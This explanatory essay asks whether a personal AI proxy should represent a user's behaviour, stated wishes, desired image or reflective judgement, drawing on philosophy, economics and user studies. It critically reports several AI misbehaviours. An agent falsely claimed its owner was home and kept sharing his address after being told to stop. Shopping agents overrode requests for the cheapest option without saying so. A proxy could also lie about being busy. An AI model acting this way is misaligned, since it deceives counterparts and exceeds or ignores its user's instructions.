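# Should a personal AI proxy represent who you are or who you want to appear to be?

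## What is a personal AI proxy, and what could it aim to represent?

A personal AI proxy is an AI system that communicates with others on behalf of one person, the user. It might answer the user's messages, attend a meeting, or exchange first messages with a possible date. The counterpart is whoever the proxy talks to, either another person or that person's own proxy.

Anyone who sets up a personal AI proxy has to decide what its messages should match. People's conduct, their stated wishes, the impression they like to make and the judgement they would reach after some thought often disagree, and a proxy answering an invitation can send only one reply. The proxy's alignment target is whatever it is meant to match or serve. This target is separate from the data that helps a developer find it. The same old emails can help a system predict what their writer would do next or work out what she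 wishes she had done.

### Assistants, writing aids and proxies

A personal AI proxy resembles two more familiar kinds of software, the AI assistant and the writing aid. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Such an assistant need not talk to anyone except its user. If it orders groceries, the shop doesn't care whose personality the order expresses. A writing aid produces text meant for other people, but the user reads it, changes it and adopts it by sending it. A proxy's message also reaches the recipient as the user's own, but the user may never have seen it.

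*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to distinguish a writing aid from an agent. A writing aid helps the user word a reply to a coworker, while an agent could in theory receive the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply on its own. The middle step needs an alignment target because "what the user might want to say" has several meanings.

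Approval prompts make this distinction harder to draw. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch text for the company's personal agent, Muse checks with the person before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A user who reads every draft before approving it has a writing aid. But company executives conceded, in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively. Someone who taps "approve" without reading has a proxy. It makes more sense to apply the three labels to exchanges than to products, since the same software can fall under all three at different times.

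In a halfway case, the agent speaks for the user but writes openly as their assistant ("Maya can't make it on Saturday"). A separate email account would make this easier. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes one, but the benefit Bell gives is privacy, since the user can forward particular messages without handing over the whole inbox. Most of what follows applies to the halfway case too, because Maya's friend still learns from software what she has supposedly decided.

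Researchers have studied AI proxies less than other roles for AI. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self. In 24 of them, AI speaks or acts for the person in social settings, while 88 treat AI as a collaborative partner, 69 as a bounded tool and 54 as a mirror for self-reflection. (A paper can fall into several groups.) The search for papers ended in July 2025, so the count predates the products below.

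### Proxies in use in 2026

Some of the most visible proxies belong to executives. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He first used it to write drafts. He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking and writing that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now consult the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring something to him. The agent changed from a writing aid to a proxy mostly because employees, rather than Allaire, now read its output first.

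Allaire's skill is a mimetic model, meaning a model trained or prompted on one person's data to act as that person would. A proxy does not have to be mimetic. An agent with access only to a user's calendar and a couple of rules about dinners can decline invitations in her name.

The Straits Times describes other personal AI proxies. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When the marketing chief of the storage company Wasabi could not attend a board meeting, a video of his avatar presented in his place. But when Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings, the students wanted to meet him instead.

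People who talk to doubles like these generally know they are talking to a double. Personal agents are different because they can work from inside the user's own accounts. OpenAI's Dots, an agent within ChatGPT, can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, previously limited to subscribers on a $100 plan, to those paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI measures the agent's performance on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Success at these errands is weak evidence of how well an agent would answer a friend. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can also send email if the user allows it, and can negotiate on the user's behalf. In one of Meta's own examples, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before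 sending them invitations to a dinner party.

When the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, he let Muse handle conversations with buyers and gave it his address as the pickup location. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* recounts that the agent accepted a lower price and sent the address to a buyer named Usman. When Usman arrived at the Toronto apartment building with his wife and daughter and messaged from outside, Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know a buyer had come. The messages had been sent from his account, in the first person. Robb says he then told the agent to stop sharing the address, but it did so again when he tested it with friends. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* also reported his complaint. This is one man's account of one sale and doesn't show how often such things happen, but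 it does show that permission to handle a conversation leaves much unsettled about what the proxy may agree to in it.

### Style and substance

"Yep I'm here!" is a good imitation of how a seller texts, but the claim it made was the problem. Sounding like someone can mean matching their style or their substance, and the difference matters for every alignment target. Style is how the user talks, including their greetings, message length, jokes and punctuation. Substance is what the user would agree to, disclose or assert. Usman had no reason to doubt the style, but nothing from Robb supported what the messages said about price, address and whereabouts.

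An experiment with a more elaborate imitation showed the same split. In *IRL Dittos*, Lee, Junuzovic and colleagues (2025) projected a life-sized head and torso of an absent intern onto a screen in an office hallway, with a cloned voice and synchronized lips, and let it talk to colleagues over four days. Twenty-one people interacted with it. One made plans with the projection to meet the real intern at a café, but copying someone's voice, however well, doesn't give a system the authority to make commitments for them. The system also mentioned a nonexistent office birthday party.

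Errors of style also do harm, some of it to the user. The projection often treated a pause as the end of a turn and interrupted. One colleague, who knew the intern only from work meetings, wondered whether to attribute the rudeness to the projection or to the intern. Other participants blamed the projection and thought no worse of the intern. The study, with one intern and a dozen interviewed colleagues, is too small to show which reaction is typical.

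A proxy that matches Maya's writing style could still misrepresent what she wants to say. For example, it could write exactly as she does and accept a dinner invitation she would have refused. Style and substance do overlap somewhat, since a warm enough tone can amount to a promise.

### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six candidates for what an AI system should align with and finds difficulties with each.

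An agent aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do. The danger is that it follows the instructions too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel's second candidate is expressed intentions, which avoids this problem because the agent does what the user means. To do so, the agent needs a good understanding of language and the culture behind it, and the user's intention may itself be misinformed or harmful.

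An agent aligned with revealed preferences does what the user's behaviour shows they prefer. The data are accessible, and economists have long studied the method. But many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and behaviour provides information only about situations the person has faced. Gabriel also doubts that an agent should defer to these preferences, because people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example, and people with few opportunities learn to want less.

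Informed preferences are what the user would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Using them removes many mistakes, but somebody has to design the filter that does this, so the approach no longer relies on observation alone. It also doesn't guarantee decent aims. Gabriel invokes David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others.

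The last two candidates depend less on what the user wants. An agent aligned with interests does what is objectively best for the user, considering goods such as health, security and social relationships. That can still be wrong, since theft may be in someone's interest. An agent aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. Gabriel favours this option because principles can combine the user's direction with limits that protect others. He admits that it leaves open which principles to adopt and who should choose them.

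Gabriel discusses these goals mainly for one person and one agent. A proxy always involves a third party, so different goals matter most.

### Four targets for a proxy

Suppose a user named Maya often cancels dinners but says she wants to accept more invitations. She also likes to seem in demand. If she thought it over, she would rather see a few friends reliably than a crowd now and then. Each of these four facts gives her proxy a different alignment target when an old friend, one of those few, invites her to dinner on Saturday.

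Revealed behaviour is what the user has done, taken as evidence of who she is or what she wants. It corresponds to Gabriel's revealed preferences, except that the agent Gabriel has in mind tries to infer preferences from behaviour, whereas a mimetic model may only reproduce the behaviour.

Stated preferences are what the user says about herself or tells the proxy to do. They include both instructions and expressed intentions, so a proxy that represents them still faces the Midas problem. Told to "accept more invitations", a sufficiently literal system could accept two dinners on the same evening.

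Idealized self-presentation is the image of herself that the user wants a given audience to have. Gabriel's list has no entry for it. The list mostly sorts wishes by what gives them authority: that the user voiced them, acted on them, or would hold them if better informed. Maya's wish to seem in demand could qualify on any of those grounds. She might tell the proxy to make her look busy, show the wish in years of coy replies, or stand by it on reflection. The wish is distinctive because it is about what her friend believes. Theories of self-presentation try to explain why people care so much about such beliefs. The matter hardly arises for an assistant that books classes, but a proxy affects the user's image with every message, even when nobody has thought about that effect.

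Reflective endorsement is the approval that the user would give after informed and unhurried thought. It is closest to Gabriel's informed preferences, but it also includes the user's own moral judgement, so it overlaps with values when the individual defines them. Maya's objective interests and her society's values are not among the four targets because other people could determine them without asking her what she thinks. They still limit what a proxy may do under any of the four targets, for example by requiring it to be honest with the friend.

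### The ideal self and the projected image

"Ideal" is ambiguous here because a user's ideal self, the person she privately wants to become, can differ from the image she wants to project. *AI-Mediated Self* finds both ideas in the papers it reviews. Of these, 48 treat the self as something people present and disclose to others, and 46 treat it as something they change through reflection and practice. The review uses college application essays to illustrate the difference. AI can polish the essay that admissions readers will see even if the applicant hasn't worked out what it should express, and an evaluation of the finished text would not detect this.

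Suppose Maya privately wants to become more sociable, and also wants to seem in demand. To become more sociable, she has to go to dinners. A proxy can put more of them in her calendar, but it can't make her sociable. Her wish to seem in demand is satisfied as soon as her friend believes she is, even if she never goes out, and a proxy can create that belief by itself with one sentence.

A proxy's settings may not show whether a user wants to appear a certain way or to be that way. The intern in the hallway experiment supplied traits for the projection, including being slightly more outgoing. Lee and colleagues link this adjustment to the hallway, where the projection was supposed to engage coworkers. The intern may have wanted to look more outgoing or to be more outgoing, or may only have thought that hallways call for it.

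A proxy represents the user's ideal self by drawing on what she says about her hopes or what she would endorse on reflection, so the ideal self is not a separate, fifth target. On reflection, she may also reject that ideal. Maya hopes to become more sociable, but she might give up that hope if she considered that she enjoys the company of four people and only tolerates everyone else.

### Four replies to one invitation

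A proxy that aimed to represent Maya's revealed behaviour would infer from her cancellations that she does not much want to go out, and would write, "Ah, I can't do Saturday, sorry! Another time soon?" A system that copied her conduct step by step would do worse, accepting now and sending the apology on Saturday afternoon.

A proxy that follows her stated preferences would reply, "Yes, I'd love to! What time, and what can I bring?" This reply ignores how likely she is to turn up.

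A proxy aiming for idealized self-presentation might reply, "Saturday's a bit mad, I've got two other things on, but let me see if I can move something for you." If her Saturday is empty, the proxy has lied to the friend. A more careful version would say only "let me see what I can do" and let the friend assume she is busy.

A proxy aiming for reflective endorsement would write, "Yes, and I'll really be there this time. I'm keeping the evening free." That promise depends on Maya's willingness to keep it, so the proxy would also need to turn down whatever else came up for Saturday, and probably to check with her before committing her so firmly.

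All four replies could be in Maya's style. Two of them accept, and both Maya and her friend would have trouble telling from an acceptance which target the proxy was using. The difference would appear if her next invitation were to a birthday party for thirty given by someone she had met once. A proxy working from her stated preferences would accept again, while one working from reflective endorsement would decline.

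## Can a proxy learn who you are from what you do?

A record of Maya's behaviour is the easiest evidence for a proxy to get. Her phone and email accounts already hold years of accepted, declined and cancelled invitations, so the proxy can learn from them without asking her any questions. The record also corrects for people's tendency to flatter themselves or forget what they did. When Maya says she wants to go out more, the proxy can check her calendar to see how often she went.

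*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026) shows how much behaviour a phone records. The researchers took screenshots from a month of phone use by 20 people and had an AI model label what each person was doing. This produced more than 360,000 labelled actions from 1,800 hours of screen time, with no effort from the participants. The researchers then trained a system, LongNAP, to predict what a person would do next. LongNAP writes a guess about what the user is doing, uses it to search its notes on the user's earlier behaviour, and makes a prediction from what it finds. The phone soon records what the user actually did, so a second model can score the match from 0 to 1 without anyone grading the predictions by hand.

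About 17% of the predicted sequences scored 0.5 or more, rising to 26% among the system's most confident predictions. That is better than it sounds, since a phone user could do thousands of things next, but 0.5 is a loose match. One sequence that scored 0.52 had the right cricket match and work dashboard, but ended with the person scrolling through YouTube comments when they had actually returned to the dashboard. The study also covers phone use in general, so it doesn't show how well such a system would predict a reply to a friend.

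### Copying and inferring

A developer can use a record like this to copy the user, as mimetic models do, or to infer what the user wants. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes ordinary personalization, in which a system learns about a user so it can respond to her, from mimetic models, which respond in her place. It defines a mimetic model's fidelity as how accurately it matches her behaviour. Fidelity is already high in chess, where researchers can use a moderate number of someone's games to train a model that plays distinctively enough to identify the player.

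An accurate proxy has drawbacks when the user behaves badly. A man who tends to make offensive comments could set up models of himself on several dating sites and offend far more people than he could alone. He might prefer to make the model more polite than he is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask, without answering, whether that would deceive the people who write to it, and whether it would be any worse than following advice on how to write polite emails. A user who makes this change is no longer asking the proxy to represent how he actually behaves.

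A system that infers tries to work out what the user wants and picks a reply that serves it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that turns screenshots into statements about the user's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. For example, it can conclude from messages with a friend that the user is getting ready for a wedding. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that engineers often prefer to learn a person's goals because the system may have to outperform the person or act in situations the person has never faced. If a friend invites Maya to spend a week in Portugal and she has never had a similar invitation, a mimetic model can only extrapolate from how she has handled dinners. A system that had worked out that she cancels dinners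 because she is worn out by Saturday evening could treat a holiday differently.

Nobody can record a want directly. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that AI agents acting for consumers rely on stand-ins for those consumers' preferences, inferred from prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details. To infer wants from behaviour, a developer needs some theory of how the two are connected.

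### Revealed preference theory

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists start from people's choices instead of utility, which they couldn't measure. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. Her choices are consistent as long as she doesn't buy coffee on another day when she could have afforded tea. An economist can check for consistency and predict what she will buy without knowing how tea makes her feel.

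On a modest reading of the theory, choices are evidence of preferences that people have in their heads. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes a stronger reading, in which choice is the basic concept and a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing choices. On this reading, Maya always does what she prefers, by definition. If she cancels, she preferred to cancel, and her remark that she would like to go out more is irrelevant.

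Amartya Sen (1973) criticised revealed preference theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, reports that Sen distinguishes preference from choice and holds that understanding a choice requires looking at factors outside it. In *Rational fools*, Sen also attacks "definitional egoism", the assumption that a person whose choices are consistent is always maximising her own utility. Suppose Maya visits a difficult uncle every Sunday out of duty. Because her visits are consistent, they serve her own interests by definition under this assumption, even though no observation of Maya has established that they do.

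According to Hédoin, defenders of a newer version of the theory reply that it never denied that people have motives, so Sen's arguments don't undermine it. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to forecast demand, since a florist can order enough roses for February without knowing why people buy them. It helps much less with a proxy. If the uncle writes to say that Maya needn't come this Sunday, a proxy that assumes she enjoys the visits would insist on coming, when she might have been relieved to stay at home.

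### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

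People don't always choose what is best for them, so the method needs some allowance for error. A common one is to assume that they are noisily rational:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here a is an action the person could take, P(a) is the probability that she takes it, and Q(a) is its value to her, including its later consequences. The exponential function, exp, turns these values into positive numbers that grow quickly, so she is much more likely to take an action that is somewhat better. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing each number by the total for all the actions gives the actual probabilities. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best.

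Suppose Maya cancels eight dinners out of ten. Cancelling is then four times as likely as going, so exp(β × [Q(cancel) − Q(go)]) equals 4, and β times the difference in value is about 1.39. We can infer only this product from her record, not β or the difference separately. If β is 1, cancelling is worth 1.39 more to her than going. If β is 10, it is worth only 0.139 more, but she acts on small differences more reliably.

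That ambiguity is fairly harmless, since she prefers to cancel either way. The sign of β is a bigger problem. As long as β is positive, whatever Maya does most often counts as what she prefers, so the rule can treat two dinners in ten as slips but not eight cancellations. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general objection that people's errors are often systematic, and that repeated errors of the same kind throw off the inference. If β were −1, the same eight cancellations would mean that going was worth 1.39 more to Maya than cancelling, and that she tended to do the opposite of what she wanted. Nobody would seriously describe all of a person's choices that way, but counting cancellations can't rule it out.

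### Goals and mistakes

Gabriel's complaint that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour is therefore hard to answer by collecting more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove how hard. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R, which contains what she wants, and a planner p, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including her skill, forgetfulness and bad habits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, p(R) = π, which describes what she does in every situation. The learning system has only π, but Armstrong and Mindermann make its task easier by assuming that it knows π perfectly.

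Maya may prefer solitude and cancel to get it, in which case R favours quiet evenings and p works well. Or she may want company but give in to tiredness on the evening, in which case R favours dinners and p has a weakness. Both pairs of R and p produce the same cancellations. A proxy that assumed she liked solitude would decline the old friend's invitation immediately, sparing the friend a late cancellation, while one that assumed she was tired would accept, and perhaps suggest lunch instead.

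Many other pairs also fit Maya's record. For any reward function, some planner produces the behaviour the system has observed, because a planner can output that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So the system can't use the record to rule out even the theory that Maya loves crowded parties above everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann show, surprisingly, that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that Maya wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants precisely whatever she does, so each cancellation is a success. A third is that she wants the reverse of whatever she does and fails every time. A program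 for any of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A believable explanation needs a longer program because it has to specify how much tiredness sways her, on which evenings and with which friends. For each believable explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which both her goals and her planner are reversed.

The argument has some weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Their claim that believable explanations are complex is a conjecture, which they support by noting, for example, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that one person's judgement of what is rational can change during an argument.

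People do guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and say that a learning system needs some too, since it can't get them from observation alone. They hope that with a few reasonable ones built in, the system could learn the rest from data.

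Ordinary assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations, but they help less in deciding whether Maya cancels because she likes solitude or because she is tired. Suppose she mostly cancels at the end of long working weeks. She could be too tired to go out, or she could enjoy solitude more when she is tired, and her record would look the same either way. Someone has to decide whether a wish that comes with tiredness is one of Maya's wishes or an obstacle to them, and her friends might disagree with each other about that, as might the engineers.

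### Two minds about potato chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people's behavior can be a misleading guide to what they want. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill it, because the guest may love the chips or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without this worry. Online platforms are in the host's position when they treat the time people spend as a sign of what they want, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can go wrong this way.

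In their model, a user scrolls through a series of posts or videos and has two decision-makers inside her. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, and when it does she carries on regardless of what system 2 thinks. The probability that system 2 is still getting something out of the session after each item is q. An average item is worth v to system 2 while its interest lasts, and W is the value of what she could have done with the time instead. The expected number of items she looks at is

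1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected benefit, as system 2 sees it, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the left-hand term covers the part of the session she values, and the right-hand term covers the rest, when she keeps scrolling and loses W with every item.

If v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0, she looks at five items on average and gains 5. Suppose the platform then tries new content, and the average session grows to eight items. If the new content is more worthwhile, raising q to 0.875, she gains 8. If it is only more tempting, raising p to 0.75 and leaving q unchanged, she gains 2. The platform sees an average of eight items in both cases. If it keeps making its content more tempting, her sessions keep getting longer and she becomes one of its most active users. Once p passes about 0.83, her expected benefit falls below zero and she deletes her account.

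A proxy could make this mistake with messages. Say Maya answers a group chat within seconds at any hour but takes two days to write back to her sister. A proxy that judged by speed and frequency would conclude that the group chat matters more to her. That may be right, or she might be glad to have the chat muted.

In this theoretical model, Kleinberg and colleagues get around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by making the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences. That seems right for chips and endless scrolling, but it is less obvious for dinners. Maya is calmer when she accepts an invitation on Tuesday than when she cancels on Saturday, but on Tuesday she doesn't have to go out yet. A developer who always favored her earlier plans would be assuming that her tiredness is never useful information.

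### Behaving for the algorithm

All these methods assume that the record shows how people behave when they aren't thinking about it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption on music listeners. They built a music player and recruited 750 people, 657 of whom remained in the analysis. Each participant listened to two five-minute sessions of songs drawn at random from the same pool. Half of the participants expected personalized recommendations at the end. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave the rest no such information.

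People who thought the algorithm was tracking their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought it was tracking their listening time rated 6.4. The songs were random, so differences in taste don't plausibly explain the gap. Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs and skip three more within the first five seconds. They used the player's other buttons more too, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the researchers, who had never mentioned those buttons.

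In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their own lives. The figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the written answers, and its results varied a good deal across ten attempts. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. Others avoid pressing "like" on songs they enjoy, keep several YouTube accounts, or use private browsing for anything embarrassing.

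The experiment was about music, and it gave people more information about the algorithm than most platforms do, so the size of the effect may not carry over to proxies. People would have a stronger motive to steer a proxy, though, because one that has learned to promise their boss an answer by midnight is a bigger problem than a bad playlist. If Maya knows that the proxy learns from her emails, she might leave work messages until morning even when she is awake and free, or write to her mother more warmly than she feels.

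This could help the proxy, since Maya would be showing it how she wants to come across. But a record she has arranged for the proxy is close to a self-description, which revealed behaviour was supposed to avoid. Even when she isn't thinking about the proxy, much of what it records has an audience. A profile built from someone's workplace messages, for example, shows how they behave towards colleagues, and their friends might not recognise them in it.

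### Knowing a user and serving her

Even a system that gets the user right could use what it knows against her wishes. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents access to the private data of 32 invented users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". For each kind of purchase, the agents recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The researchers tested 13 models in about 325,000 trials.

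Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of purchase for which they gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with a gap between rich and poor users of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. About a third of the gap for flights remained when the agents had only the inbox and no profile stating the user's wealth, because emails about investments and pensions revealed it.

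These results don't prove that the agents served anyone badly, since richer people may well want a better seat, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. So the researchers also had the users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended options that cost $336 on average for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so how far an agent overrides such a request depends heavily on the model. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price.

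Part of the trouble may be that the agents made inferences about a type of person. Many wealthy travellers pay for comfort, but this Alex had asked not to. Reusens and colleagues note that language models told to act as a particular kind of user can behave stereotypically, and something similar may have happened here. The users were invented and each trial was a single request, so the study can't show how often real customers overpay. It also tested shopping, where the user can at least look at the price. A proxy's choice may cost someone else money. Suppose Maya tells her proxy to suggest somewhere cheap for dinner with a friend, but it has read her pension statements and suggests an expensive restaurant. Her friend will have to pay for half of the meal.

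Blocking the agents' access to users' finances removed most of the gap. Blocking employment details instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the agent relied more on the financial data it could still read. Exact instructions worked better than general ones. When users named a maximum price, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured costlier flights for rich users.

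## Can a proxy learn who you are from what you tell it?

A personal AI proxy, like most of the shopping agents, might do better if its user told it exactly what she wanted. She can give it an instruction ("accept more invitations") or a self-description ("I'm quiet until I know people").

A proxy should give a person's instructions more weight than their past behaviour. If Maya tells her proxy to accept more invitations, her past cancellations don't make the instruction wrong. She may be trying to change, and a proxy that overruled her because of her calendar would hold her to her old habits.

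Maya can also tell her proxy about situations she has never faced, such as the week in Portugal. She can say that she would go with close friends but wouldn't share a room. She can also explain that she cancels dinners because she is tired, and that she wishes she didn't cancel them, which her calendar alone couldn't show.

People don't tell a proxy much about themselves. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the preferences people state as often highly informative but typically sparse, so developers frequently rely on behaviour instead. Maya might write three lines on a settings page for a proxy that will answer hundreds of messages.

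The model has to fill in what you don't tell it. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a user from a real conversation with an AI assistant, and another play that user from the description. They note that the simulator often falls back on generic behaviour when the description leaves something out. Comparing the simulated conversation with the real one and revising the description raised the average faithfulness score from 3.4 out of 10 to 4.9 after one round, and to 6.1 after ten. Maya could correct her proxy in much the same way, but she would have to read what it wrote.

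Most of the experiments below test whether a model can use people's words to predict what they will say or do. They show how far a proxy can trust a self-description, which can be inaccurate in a way that an instruction can't. They are less relevant to whether a proxy should follow an instruction.

### Gambling by proxy

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's written instructions with their past choices. Between February and April 2026, 267 adults in the United States each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look at their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents' predictions. One randomly selected decision, made by the participant or by an agent,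 counted for real money, so a careless prompt could cost them money.

One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, was given only a participant's first 13 choices and correctly predicted 74% of the later decisions. Another was given only the prompt and predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the participant predicted 65%, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt added six. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt, as long as they weren't easy ones, such as picking a lottery that was plainly better.

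The weakness was in what people wrote. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt from the same 13 choices, an agent using it predicted 73% of the later decisions, about as many as the agent that saw the choices themselves. A prompt can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. They also used "expected" and "value" far more often, while people preferred words like "highest" and "chance".

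Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, while the rest got the same result from both. The advantage of choices was greatest among people whose preferences reversed in a way inconsistent with the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so according to the theory the preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general type for each participant. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of the agent with the prompt, but only 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Among people with no reversals, there was no significant difference between the agents.

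Ellis and Huang suggest that this may be because these people's preferences have more parts to explain. Maya's preferences about dinners may be like this. Whether she wants to go could depend on who is coming, how far away the dinner is, how her week has been and whether she cancelled on the same friend last time. She can weigh all of this in a second or two but would struggle to write it down.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% of participants chose the more accurate of the two agents to act for them, a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, so they misjudged how well they had explained themselves. Letting Maya choose between "learn from my instructions" and "learn from my history" in a settings menu might not help her much.

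Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except when a participant's prompt and choices pointed to different lotteries. Given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases and GPT in 49%. The company that supplies the model may therefore partly decide whether Maya's proxy follows her instructions or her past choices.

A gap of three points is small, and lotteries are very different from friendships. The test also treated participants' later choices as the correct answers. If a participant wrote "play it safe" because he was trying to gamble less, and then gambled anyway, the agent that followed his instruction lost points. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what someone prefers when their words and choices differ, for example because people want to look good. People probably care less about looking good when they choose lotteries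 than when they answer dinner invitations.

### Hours of self-description

A few lines about lotteries are a weak test of how much people can tell a model about themselves. Researchers collect far more information when they build digital twins, which are models that predict an individual person's answers and choices.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The model's answers matched 69% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as politics, religion and race. The participants themselves matched only 81% of their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. The study's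 well-known 85% figure is 69 divided by 81.

In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and reran the twins with Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from interviews matched 69.4% of answers, only slightly more than they had two years earlier. Adding people's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%. The participants' own consistency was 79.5% in the new analysis.

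For the same paper, participants also wrote a short paragraph describing themselves. Twins built from it matched 59.7% of their answers, compared with 60.4% for twins given only demographic details. Answers to an interviewer's questions were much more useful. Even when the researchers randomly deleted four-fifths of the transcript, accuracy was 67.1%. Going by these numbers, Maya's proxy would learn more by interviewing her for 25 minutes than by asking for a bio.

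Interviews didn't help with money. Participants had also played games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. No twin that worked from a prompt predicted their choices more closely than a guess of the group's average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A proxy might talk convincingly about Maya's generosity and still misjudge how much she would put towards a colleague's leaving present. (Several of the researchers now have stakes in companies that simulate people, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.)

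*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used surveys instead. Over four rounds in early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent about two and a half hours answering questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else. The AI twins built from their answers scored about 72% on held-back questions. The participants scored 82% when they answered those questions again, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

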